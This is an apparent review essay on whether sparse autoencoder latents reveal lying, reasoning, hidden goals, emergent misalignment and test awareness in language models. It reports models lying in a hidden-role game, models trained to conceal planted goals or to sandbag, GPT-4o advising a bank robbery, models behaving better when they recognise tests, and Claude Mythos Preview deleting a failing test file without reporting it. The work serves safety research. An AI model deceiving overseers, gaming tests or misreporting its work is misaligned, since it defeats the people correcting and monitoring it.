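A refusal is easy to see in a model's answer, but a lie may not be. "I have no hidden goal" could be true or a lie, depending on whether the model has one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. Beliefs are hard to establish, so the paper accepts any of three kinds of evidence: the conversation clearly shows the truth, the model gives a different answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

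In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts did not reveal which denial was the lie. A detector that uses activations from several tokens and layers distinguished the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Activations can therefore contain information about lying that is absent from the text.

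A latent labelled "deception" may not use this information. Like Claude 3 Sonnet's deception latents, it usually gets its label from passages about other people's deception. A story about a swindler contains words such as "trick" and "betray", but a model that lies to a user tends to write as an honest speaker would. The latent may therefore fire on the story but not on the lie.

### A game that rewards lying

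In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked labelled latents while models lied in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win and includes an invented record of the earlier rounds. The model secretly leads the smaller faction, which wins at once if the players elect its leader president. In round six, just before the model gives its speech as a candidate, two players ask which faction it belongs to. The rules forbid lying in speeches but also state that nobody enforces this.

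All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10.

To find latents for deception, the researchers searched the text labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Only latent 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably when the model lied. Four others were inactive in most of the examples. Their labels were "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts".

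DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how often each latent fired, so readers cannot calculate its recall. They also give no comparison with honest speeches in the same game. That comparison matters most for latent 5665, because a latent for secrecy could fire throughout a game about hidden roles, whether or not the player is lying.

They then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents from an SAE made by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Turning down the latents labelled as deception, one at a time, did not stop the model from lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

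Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it made the text much less coherent. Turning up a latent for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest. So at least one labelled latent could affect lying, although turning such latents down didn't reliably prevent it.

The game may also be a poor test of a deception latent. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw any conclusion about spontaneous deception because of the instruction to win ruthlessly. A model might represent its false statements as good play rather than as deception, in which case a deception latent could be inactive during the game even if it worked well elsewhere.

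### Latents chosen without labels

The same researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted its answers by whether it made the trade, identified the trade without making it, or did neither. They then ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the trading and refusal groups. When they plotted the latent activations in two dimensions, the two groups formed separate clusters.

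These patterns probably have little to do with deception. The labels of the top latents were "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". An answer that places an order contains quantities and trading terms, so such latents could separate the groups by topic alone. Also, a model that trades on inside information lies only if it conceals the trade, and the three categories do not record whether it did.

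In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) chose latents using examples closer to the target behavior. They took a set of questions and answers, added instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the latents whose activations differed most between the two instructions. They tested these latents on a text version of the game Among Us, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting caught. Two latents detected deception well in the game, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

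This is a better result for SAEs than the one in *The Secret Agenda*, because the latents worked in a setting very different from the examples used to choose them. But the researchers scored the latents on how well they identified impostors. Impostors also plan murders and pretend to do tasks, so a latent could identify them without representing dishonesty.

Linear probes trained on similar examples also did well on the model's speech. One reached an AUROC of 0.98, even without the model's reasoning or the prompt as input. Its AUROC was only 0.65 across all actions, most of which were not speech.

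### Dense activations and latents on Gemma 2 27B

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) compared lie detectors that read a model's activations directly with detectors that read its SAE latents. The activations came from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the latents came from passing those activations through a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents. The detectors were trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The SAE detectors could use all the latents, so the comparison does not depend on finding one good latent.

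The tests came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models:

- In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, the model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks an answer it believes is wrong to a question about a dangerous subject.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

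These are the AUROC scores for logistic regression, the simplest of the trained detectors. The last two columns give a rough upper limit, from a probe trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half. The probe used the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

| Test | Activations | Latents | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
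| Convincing Game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender Secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Switching the detectors from activations to latents made little difference, and both versions were near or below chance on three of the four tests. The ceilings were much higher, so both the activations and the latents contained information about the lies. Most of what the detectors learned from DolusChat did not carry over to other lies.

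A score of 0.35 is worse than guessing, so the detector tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction for ordinary fabrication reverses when a model denies having dangerous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the detector responds to wording. The lies in this test are denials that may sound like cautious refusals, while the honest answers admit to knowing something dangerous.

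Moustafa and colleagues describe the harm-pressure tests as the main exception to the overall result, because some detectors scored higher on them with latents. The evidence for this exception is weak. The largest gain was in recall on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, where a detector that uses products of pairs of inputs caught 36 percent of lies, up from 20 percent. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably just flagging more answers, whether or not they were lies. Averaged over all the methods, AUROC fell from 0.46 to 0.42 on this test and stayed at 0.51 on Harm-Pressure Choice.

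The study covers one layer and one SAE, and includes no tests of statistical significance. Its results fit Apollo Research's earlier finding that SAE probes did no better than linear probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, but the dense detectors in this study performed too poorly to show how well good ones can work.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with far more varied training data, 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They tested their detectors on Chinese models' answers, some of them false, to politically sensitive questions. All four types of detector, including one that simply averages linear probes from several layers, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. They used newer models and different tests, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement. They also compared their detectors with language models that read transcripts,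 not with SAEs, so it is unclear whether latents would benefit as much from better data.

### "Reasoning" latents and a few inserted words

Reasoning is easier to study than lying because there are many examples of it. Several groups have reported latents for reasoning, usually found by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. But worked solutions also use phrases such as "wait" and "let me" more often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the latents respond to such phrases rather than to reasoning.

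They began with an ordinary contrastive search. They ran 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text through a model, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every latent's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation *s*:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

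The researchers took the top 100 latents as candidates. For each one, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into the general text. In the simplest version, they put three such tokens at the start of a passage. A latent that represents reasoning should barely respond, because adding three tokens to a recipe or a news report does not turn it into reasoning.

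Ma and colleagues ran the test in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, inserting tokens clearly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the candidate latents. Across all 22, the range was 43 to 96 percent.

These figures include small effects, with *d* as low as 0.2. Counting only large effects, with *d* of at least 0.8, they ranged from 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations. Inserted words also did not always reproduce the full response. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, they raised the median candidate's average activation from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning text. Word cues therefore explain much, but not all, of what many of these latents respond to.

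A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples for the latents that passed this test. It proposed what each latent responds to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step descriptions. It fired on instructions for packing china plates, but not on a reworded explanation of how to multiply large numbers. Ma and colleagues checked 248 latents from the main configurations in this way and judged none of them to be a genuine reasoning feature.

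This last standard is very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, with five attempts of each kind per round, and a handful could be enough for a latent to fail. Even a latent that was right 90 percent of the time would probably fail. The counterexamples therefore show that "reasoning" is not an exact description of the latent, but they don't show how often the latent would mislead someone who relied on it.

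The study also has no linear probe for comparison, so it does not show whether the models have a direction for reasoning that the SAEs missed. The models read passages from existing datasets, so the experiments did not test whether any latent tracks a model's own reasoning as it works on a problem.

### Why sparsity favours stable cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect latents for cues. They treat the activation on reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

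$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction *v*₁. The second part, *g*, stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps, and is spread at random over many other directions.

Suppose the SAE has a latent for each of these directions. With the usual sparsity penalty λ, the best solution shrinks each latent's activation by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Let *a* and *b* both be 1 and λ be 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8. If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, its size along each is typically about 0.1, so most of it falls below the cutoff. Only about 1 percent of its squared length remains, compared with 64 percent for the cue. If the varied part were spread over four directions, about half of its squared length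 would remain.

The SAE drops the varied part because each piece of it is too small to justify the sparsity penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which can keep only a few of the many small pieces. Dropping the varied part differs from feature absorption, in which one latent fires in place of another.

The argument assumes that the behaviour has no stable direction of its own. If all reasoning shared one, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps a cue. The argument applies to lying only if lies also lack a shared direction. Linear probes have succeeded on political falsehoods, which suggests that at least some lies share a direction, so sparsity alone would not force an SAE to drop it. That direction could still appear too rarely in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn a latent for it.

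### The same test for deception latents

Researchers could adapt the test by comparing honest and deceptive answers to choose candidate latents, then collecting the words that activate each candidate most, which might include "secret", "trust me" or "honestly". Inserting these words into honest answers would show whether the words alone are enough to activate the latent. Researchers could also rewrite lies in plainer language that is still false, and check whether the latent still activates.

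They would also need to separate lying from a conversation that merely contains a lie. The training data of Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest a way to do this. In many of their examples, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is yes or no. Each reply is sometimes true and sometimes false. Two hypothetical latents would then behave differently on the reply:

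| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up | Latent for "this conversation contains an earlier lie" | Latent for "this reply is a lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Off | Off |
| Honest | No | Off | On |
| Lie | Yes | On | On |
| Lie | No | On | Off |

A latent for deception as a topic might well follow the third column. It would do well on a test that used only the first and third rows, because either latent separates the honest case from the deceptive one there. A test needs the second and fourth rows to distinguish the two latents.

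Most of these conversations were not written by the model whose activations the researchers read, so a latent that passed could still miss the model's own lies. A final test would use a model's own statements when the text alone does not show which are false, as with the two denials of a hidden goal. Researchers should also run a dense probe on every test, to check that the activations contain the information the latents are meant to detect.

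### What a high contrastive score identifies

Even a latent that passed these tests might be useless for stopping a model from lying. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines scores that researchers use to find latents, including correlations, differences between group averages and probe weights. These scores all measure how activations and behaviour vary together on the prompts used. In general, they are not enough to determine what would happen if someone changed the activation.

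For example, suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, so it gets the highest possible score, but changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary prompts can't reveal this, however many are run, because the two numbers never differ.

What researchers want to know before steering is the average effect of a small change Δ on the output *F*. Guo and colleagues calculate it from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation *H*:

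$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

They tested this on four language models with tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

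Among latents whose removal changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than random guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens.

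A latent with a high contrastive score is therefore a reasonable candidate, but the score does not show which difference between the two sets of examples the latent responds to, or what steering with it would do. This is consistent with the results for the two Among Us latents, which detected deception but could not be used to reduce lying.

The gradient was accurate for small changes and fairly reliable up to a latent's highest observed activation, but at five times that level it was badly wrong for most latents. Templeton and colleagues often steered Claude 3 Sonnet at five or ten times the maximum activation, so the effects of steering that strongly need to be tested directly.

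## Hidden objectives, harmful personas and awareness of being tested

SAEs have a better record in audits where researchers did not choose the feature in advance. In 2025, SAEs helped auditors find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and helped OpenAI explain why training on bad advice can make a model malicious. Anthropic used them to look for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests as tests. The researchers started with a suspicion, a behaviour or a pair of models, and used activations to decide which latents to examine. A simpler comparison of activations, without an SAE, might have led to some of the same findings.

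### A goal planted for auditors to find

In early 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate the model. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, even with answers people would not like. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges, and a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in that scoring.

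Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt such a model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher for including film recommendations, needless decimal places or reminders to vote. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploit all but five of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it seems to have learned the general goal and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the goal. An automated interviewer easily extracted confessions before this stage but almost never afterwards.

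*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools, reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the goal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that some teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and traced it to the training data. The SAE in that game was unusually well suited to the task because its training text included the synthetic documents about reward models. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its developer might have no text describing that goal to include in the SAE's training.

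The replication used an ordinary SAE that had not been trained on those documents. The researchers summed each latent's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's answer, over many prompts, and examined the top 20 latents. One of them, latent 30277, fired where the model exploited a bias, even though the behaviours, such as giving a country's population in brackets or recommending a film, had only the hidden goal in common. It also fired on the synthetic documents that described the biases.

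An auditor might still have passed over latent 30277. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. A description based on ordinary text would not have mentioned reward models, so the auditor would have had to look at where the latent fired in this model's answers. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding when they interpreted the latent. They did not run another auditing game, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a team that didn't know.

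In the original game, ordinary prompting might have been enough. A model that doesn't reveal its goal as an assistant may reveal it in another role. Auditors can have the model write the user's next message, or continue a third-person passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original model, writing the user's message revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and continuing the passage did so in 11.4 percent. At that rate, at least one of twenty continuations would have revealed such information about 91 percent of the time. On the replicated model, both techniques failed almost completely, but latent 30277 still responded to the biases. SAEs may therefore be most useful when a model has learned to hide its goal in every role.

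Searching the training data is another option. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers had an AI agent play the same game with chat, data search and interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed by asking the model for travel advice about Switzerland. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Both interpretability tools and data search were key to finding the goal. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

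### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with synthetic documents about it, and used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model by chatting with it, with or without one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

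The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which has a second language model write many texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the target model and listed the 50 most active latents on each token, leaving out tokens whose latents had no common theme. It did not compare the target with the original Llama, so the list mixed latents that the planted behaviour had strengthened with those that such questions normally activate.

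SAEs did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. These are the numbers of successful attempts on the version that learned from synthetic documents and had the weaker training against confession:

| Tool | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations) | 14 |
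| Generated openings for the model's answers | 15 |
| Generated text to continue | 15 |

The SAE highlighted latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had used to refine their tools, so the result may overstate how well SAEs work. Even on this model, two methods that didn't need access to activations did better.

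The agent sometimes missed a hidden behaviour even when the SAE surfaced relevant latents. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the program. The SAE surfaced latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the behaviour. A human auditor might have used this clue better, so the poor result for SAEs may be partly due to the agent.

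A latent can also reveal a secret only while the model is using that secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models that hide facts such as the user's gender. Descriptions of active latents helped auditors guess the secret, but lists of tokens drawn from the model's internal activity helped more. On two of the tasks, including the one about gender, auditors succeeded more than 90 percent of the time by writing the start of the model's answer or having the model write the user's message. When auditors asked for the secret directly, the model could refuse without using the secret at all, so latents had nothing to detect.

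In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests. They did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too much time. When the researchers later applied SAEs to two of these models, some of the most active latents concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. The researchers disagreed about how useful these results would have been to the auditors. A model that is simply weak might activate the same latents, and the auditors had no access to the original models for comparison.

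Auditors who do have both versions of a model may not need a dictionary. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after narrow training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than prompt-based methods. But narrow training changes only a small part of what a model represents, so this method may find planted behaviours more easily than ones that develop during ordinary training.

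### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers had both versions of their models and knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank.

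To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. They applied this SAE to GPT-4o before and after the extra training, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They calculated how much each latent's average activation changed, averaged this change over nine misaligned models, each trained on different data, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and selected the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at least 90 percent of its answers coherent.

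Each latent's number is its rank by size of increase. The latent with the strongest effect was number 10, and another of the final ten was number 573. The size of the increase therefore helped narrow 2.1 million latents down to 1,000, but it did not show which of those 1,000 mattered most.

Latent 10 fires on toxic speech, usually by morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get past a model's refusals by giving it a new character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. When they strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When they pushed the misaligned models in the opposite direction, the models gave fewer misaligned answers. Other latents were related to different kinds of bad behaviour:

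| Latent | What activates it | Connection with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10, toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | Steering with it produces more advice to break the law, but not more factual errors |
| 31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Steering with it can produce factual errors |
| 55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Steering with it produces absurd answers; more active after training on obviously bad advice |
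| 249, understatement | Stories that play down something important | More active after training on subtly bad advice |

This suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. In its original training, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens that character, including its other habits.

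Someone reading only the descriptions would probably not have picked out these latents. A search for "misaligned" would have been unlikely to turn up "sarcasm in fiction", and a dictionary of this size probably has many latents for toxic speech. The comparison showed which latents the extra training had strengthened, and steering showed which of those could cause the behaviour. Wang and colleagues observed that these latents fire over long stretches of text, on words with no obvious connection to the concept. They therefore seem to depend less on particular words than many supposed reasoning latents, which respond to inserted tokens.

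The search relied on prompts that bring out the known behaviour. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents by how much their activation increased on the data used for the extra training, latent 10 and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone reading the descriptions of those 100 might have become suspicious without knowing about the malicious answers. But the researchers could not confirm which latents mattered without a test for the behaviour.

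### A warning before the behaviour appears

In the study, the increase in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had selected this latent using nine of the misaligned models, which makes the result less impressive. However, the comparison also included models trained on subtly bad advice, which had not been used to select the latent.

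In a harder test, which mixed good and bad training data, models became misaligned when 25 percent of the health advice was bad or 75 percent of the code was insecure. Latent 10 was already substantially more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, although those models gave no misaligned answers. A developer who saw this increase could check the data before training on more of it. The result doesn't establish that the models with 5 percent bad data would ever have misbehaved, so the increase could be an early warning or a false alarm, depending on what the developer does next.

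Latent 10 also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model gave no misaligned answers on the 44 prompts, but it was more deceptive than a model trained on honest solutions. For example, it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have.

Wang and colleagues repeated their search on this model and found a latent for deception. It fires on conversations where one character lies to another, much like the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model scored higher on tests for false claims about tools, for removing safety checks and for inventing facts about events after its training. A latent that fires on deception as a topic can therefore affect the model's own behavior. In the game based on Secret Hitler, turning down labelled deception latents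 one at a time had not stopped a model from lying. OpenAI's preliminary experiment tested only strengthening the latent, so it does not show whether suppressing it would have made the cheating model honest, or whether the latent could detect individual lies.

### What the dictionary added to a difference of means

The ranking of latents is closely related to a difference of means. As with the refusal direction, the difference between the two models' average activations is the sum of contributions from individual latents, plus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE therefore splits that difference into parts that people can interpret and test separately.

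Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, used the undivided difference, subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. They used the same method to find directions for particular kinds of misalignment. An SAE therefore isn't needed just to control the behaviour. The two groups studied different models, so their results don't show which directions work better.

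Soligo and colleagues had to decide which kinds of misalignment to look for, whereas the SAE led Wang and colleagues at OpenAI to consider some they had not listed, such as sarcasm and understatement. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. But they also had evidence for a malicious persona that did not come from the SAE. When they trained o3-mini to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

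They also describe their case as relatively easy. They knew about the behaviour in advance, a language model could recognise it, and the extra training was short and narrow. The malicious persona was probably one of the largest changes it produced. After months of varied training, thousands of latents might change for harmless reasons.

Another group partly replicated the work on two much smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after training them on bad medical advice. They first took the misaligned model's average activation just before its answers and subtracted the original model's. They then looked for the 200 latents, out of about 131,000, whose directions were most similar to this difference of means. These included latents for evil characters, fictional villains, psychological manipulation and cruelty. Strengthening the latent for evil characters made Llama describe plans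 for mass destruction. In each model, setting ten selected latents to zero made misaligned answers much rarer but did not eliminate them.

The replication also showed why a comparison needs a control. Many of the latents also became stronger in models trained on *good* medical advice, though usually by less. A developer who looked only at the increase might have raised an alarm about harmless training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up its comparison so that changes due only to the training topic cancel out. The researchers then choose by hand among the top 200 latents for each topic, favouring descriptions that mention things like harmful content, manipulation or mockery. This makes the list easier to use, but it could exclude a latent for misbehaviour that nobody expected.

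The training text also mattered. SAEs trained only on ordinary text revealed substantially fewer latents connected with misalignment than SAEs trained on conversations. Kissane and colleagues had found a similar pattern for refusal. OpenAI's SAE was also trained on ordinary text and still found the toxic persona, but it was 16 times larger and came from a much more capable model.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

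A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than in normal use. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers noticed that the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. They wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and whether recognising them improved its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, compares two versions of the model, one from early in the later stages of training and one from the end. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one version, checked that it also worked on others, and ranked latents by how much their activation on several sets of prompts had increased between the two versions. Some prompts tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence or blackmailing someone.

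The four latents that stood out on these prompts were labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase there could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being in a test. Activations on ordinary documents, the control, changed very little.

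None of the four labels mentions tests. The researchers inferred the connection from where the latents fired, and had to pick them out of lists that also included latents for JavaScript code and for punctuation in data files. The comparison put the relevant latents near the top, but the researchers needed to suspect that testing was involved to recognise them. The same lists contained no latents for deception or secrecy. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that training had not made the model deceptive, since the search could have missed such latents.

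The researchers then suppressed each of the four latents, and six others related to fiction, simulation or tests, one at a time. They also suppressed four directions found without an SAE. Each was the difference between activations on two short prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is in a test and one stating that it is talking to a user. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test more than 80 percent of the time on 100 artificial scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, though most had a smaller effect or none. Steering with ten random latents caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour did not come just from disturbing the model.

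The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even with the strongest suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the artificial scenarios. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the newer model's good behaviour.

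It is less clear exactly what the researchers suppressed. A latent for fake or suspicious content could help a model recognise real fraud as well as staged tests. With that latent suppressed, the model might comply with a harmful request because it had become less sensitive to suspicious content in general, rather than because it treated the situation as real. In one example, the model used private data for training while stating that this broke the rules. Anthropic also considers it possible that some of the directions mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, although the directions' descriptions and examples make this less likely.

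The latents were also poor predictors of what the model would do without steering. The researchers tested them on 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They would therefore have made an unreliable monitor, even though changing them could influence the model's behaviour.

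### Later audits and a missing latent

The simple directions were about as effective as the latents, though the comparison is rough because the researchers did not scale the two kinds of direction in the same way. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour were the latent for fake or suspicious content and the difference between a prompt about a fictional scenario and one about a real scenario. If researchers already suspect that a model recognises tests, a pair of sentences may be enough to find a direction for that recognition.

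In its later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only directions computed from differences between paired prompts to suppress the model's recognition of tests, and used SAEs to compare versions of the model during training. One of the four directions moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. In the SAE comparison, latents for AI in science fiction became less active on test scenarios, and the researchers found nothing especially worrying.

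The question has become more pressing as models have improved. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour were still modest. Anthropic also reported that month that Claude Mythos 5 often recognises tests or reasons about how its work will be graded, but does not always say so.

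An earlier audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, included a search for a latent that represents reasoning about a grader. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but a tool that translates activations into text produced explanations about a grader on roughly 10 percent of the tokens, including a worry about losing points for deleting tests.

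The SAE showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules at the moment of the deletion, and others suggesting that the action might be harmful or illegal, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic still trusted the written explanations that the model was thinking about how a grader would react, because there were so many of them, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. It is not certain that the SAE missed anything, since the model's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests and the explanations could partly reflect that. The researchers also did not check whether thoughts of a grader had influenced the deletion.

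## Whether a dictionary is the right tool for a known target

In the audits, SAEs were most useful when researchers did not yet know which concept mattered, as when they found latents for sarcasm in GPT-4o. In a position paper, Peng and colleagues argue more generally that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones.

### Known and unknown concepts

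Here, a concept counts as known if someone has to specify it before the work starts, as in detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic. In a discovery task, the concept is the result of the work, though it may already be familiar. For example, a researcher who studies news headlines knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

The negative results that Peng and colleagues review all concern known concepts. Besides the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that uses synthetic texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model mention a concept.

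One of their main positive examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of texts with a measured outcome, such as how many people engaged with a headline. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts, picked the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or direct prompting, and people rated them as more helpful.

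The other main example comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude Haiku 3.5 writes poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the next line, which ended with that word. Few people would have thought to train a probe for rabbits at that point in the poem.
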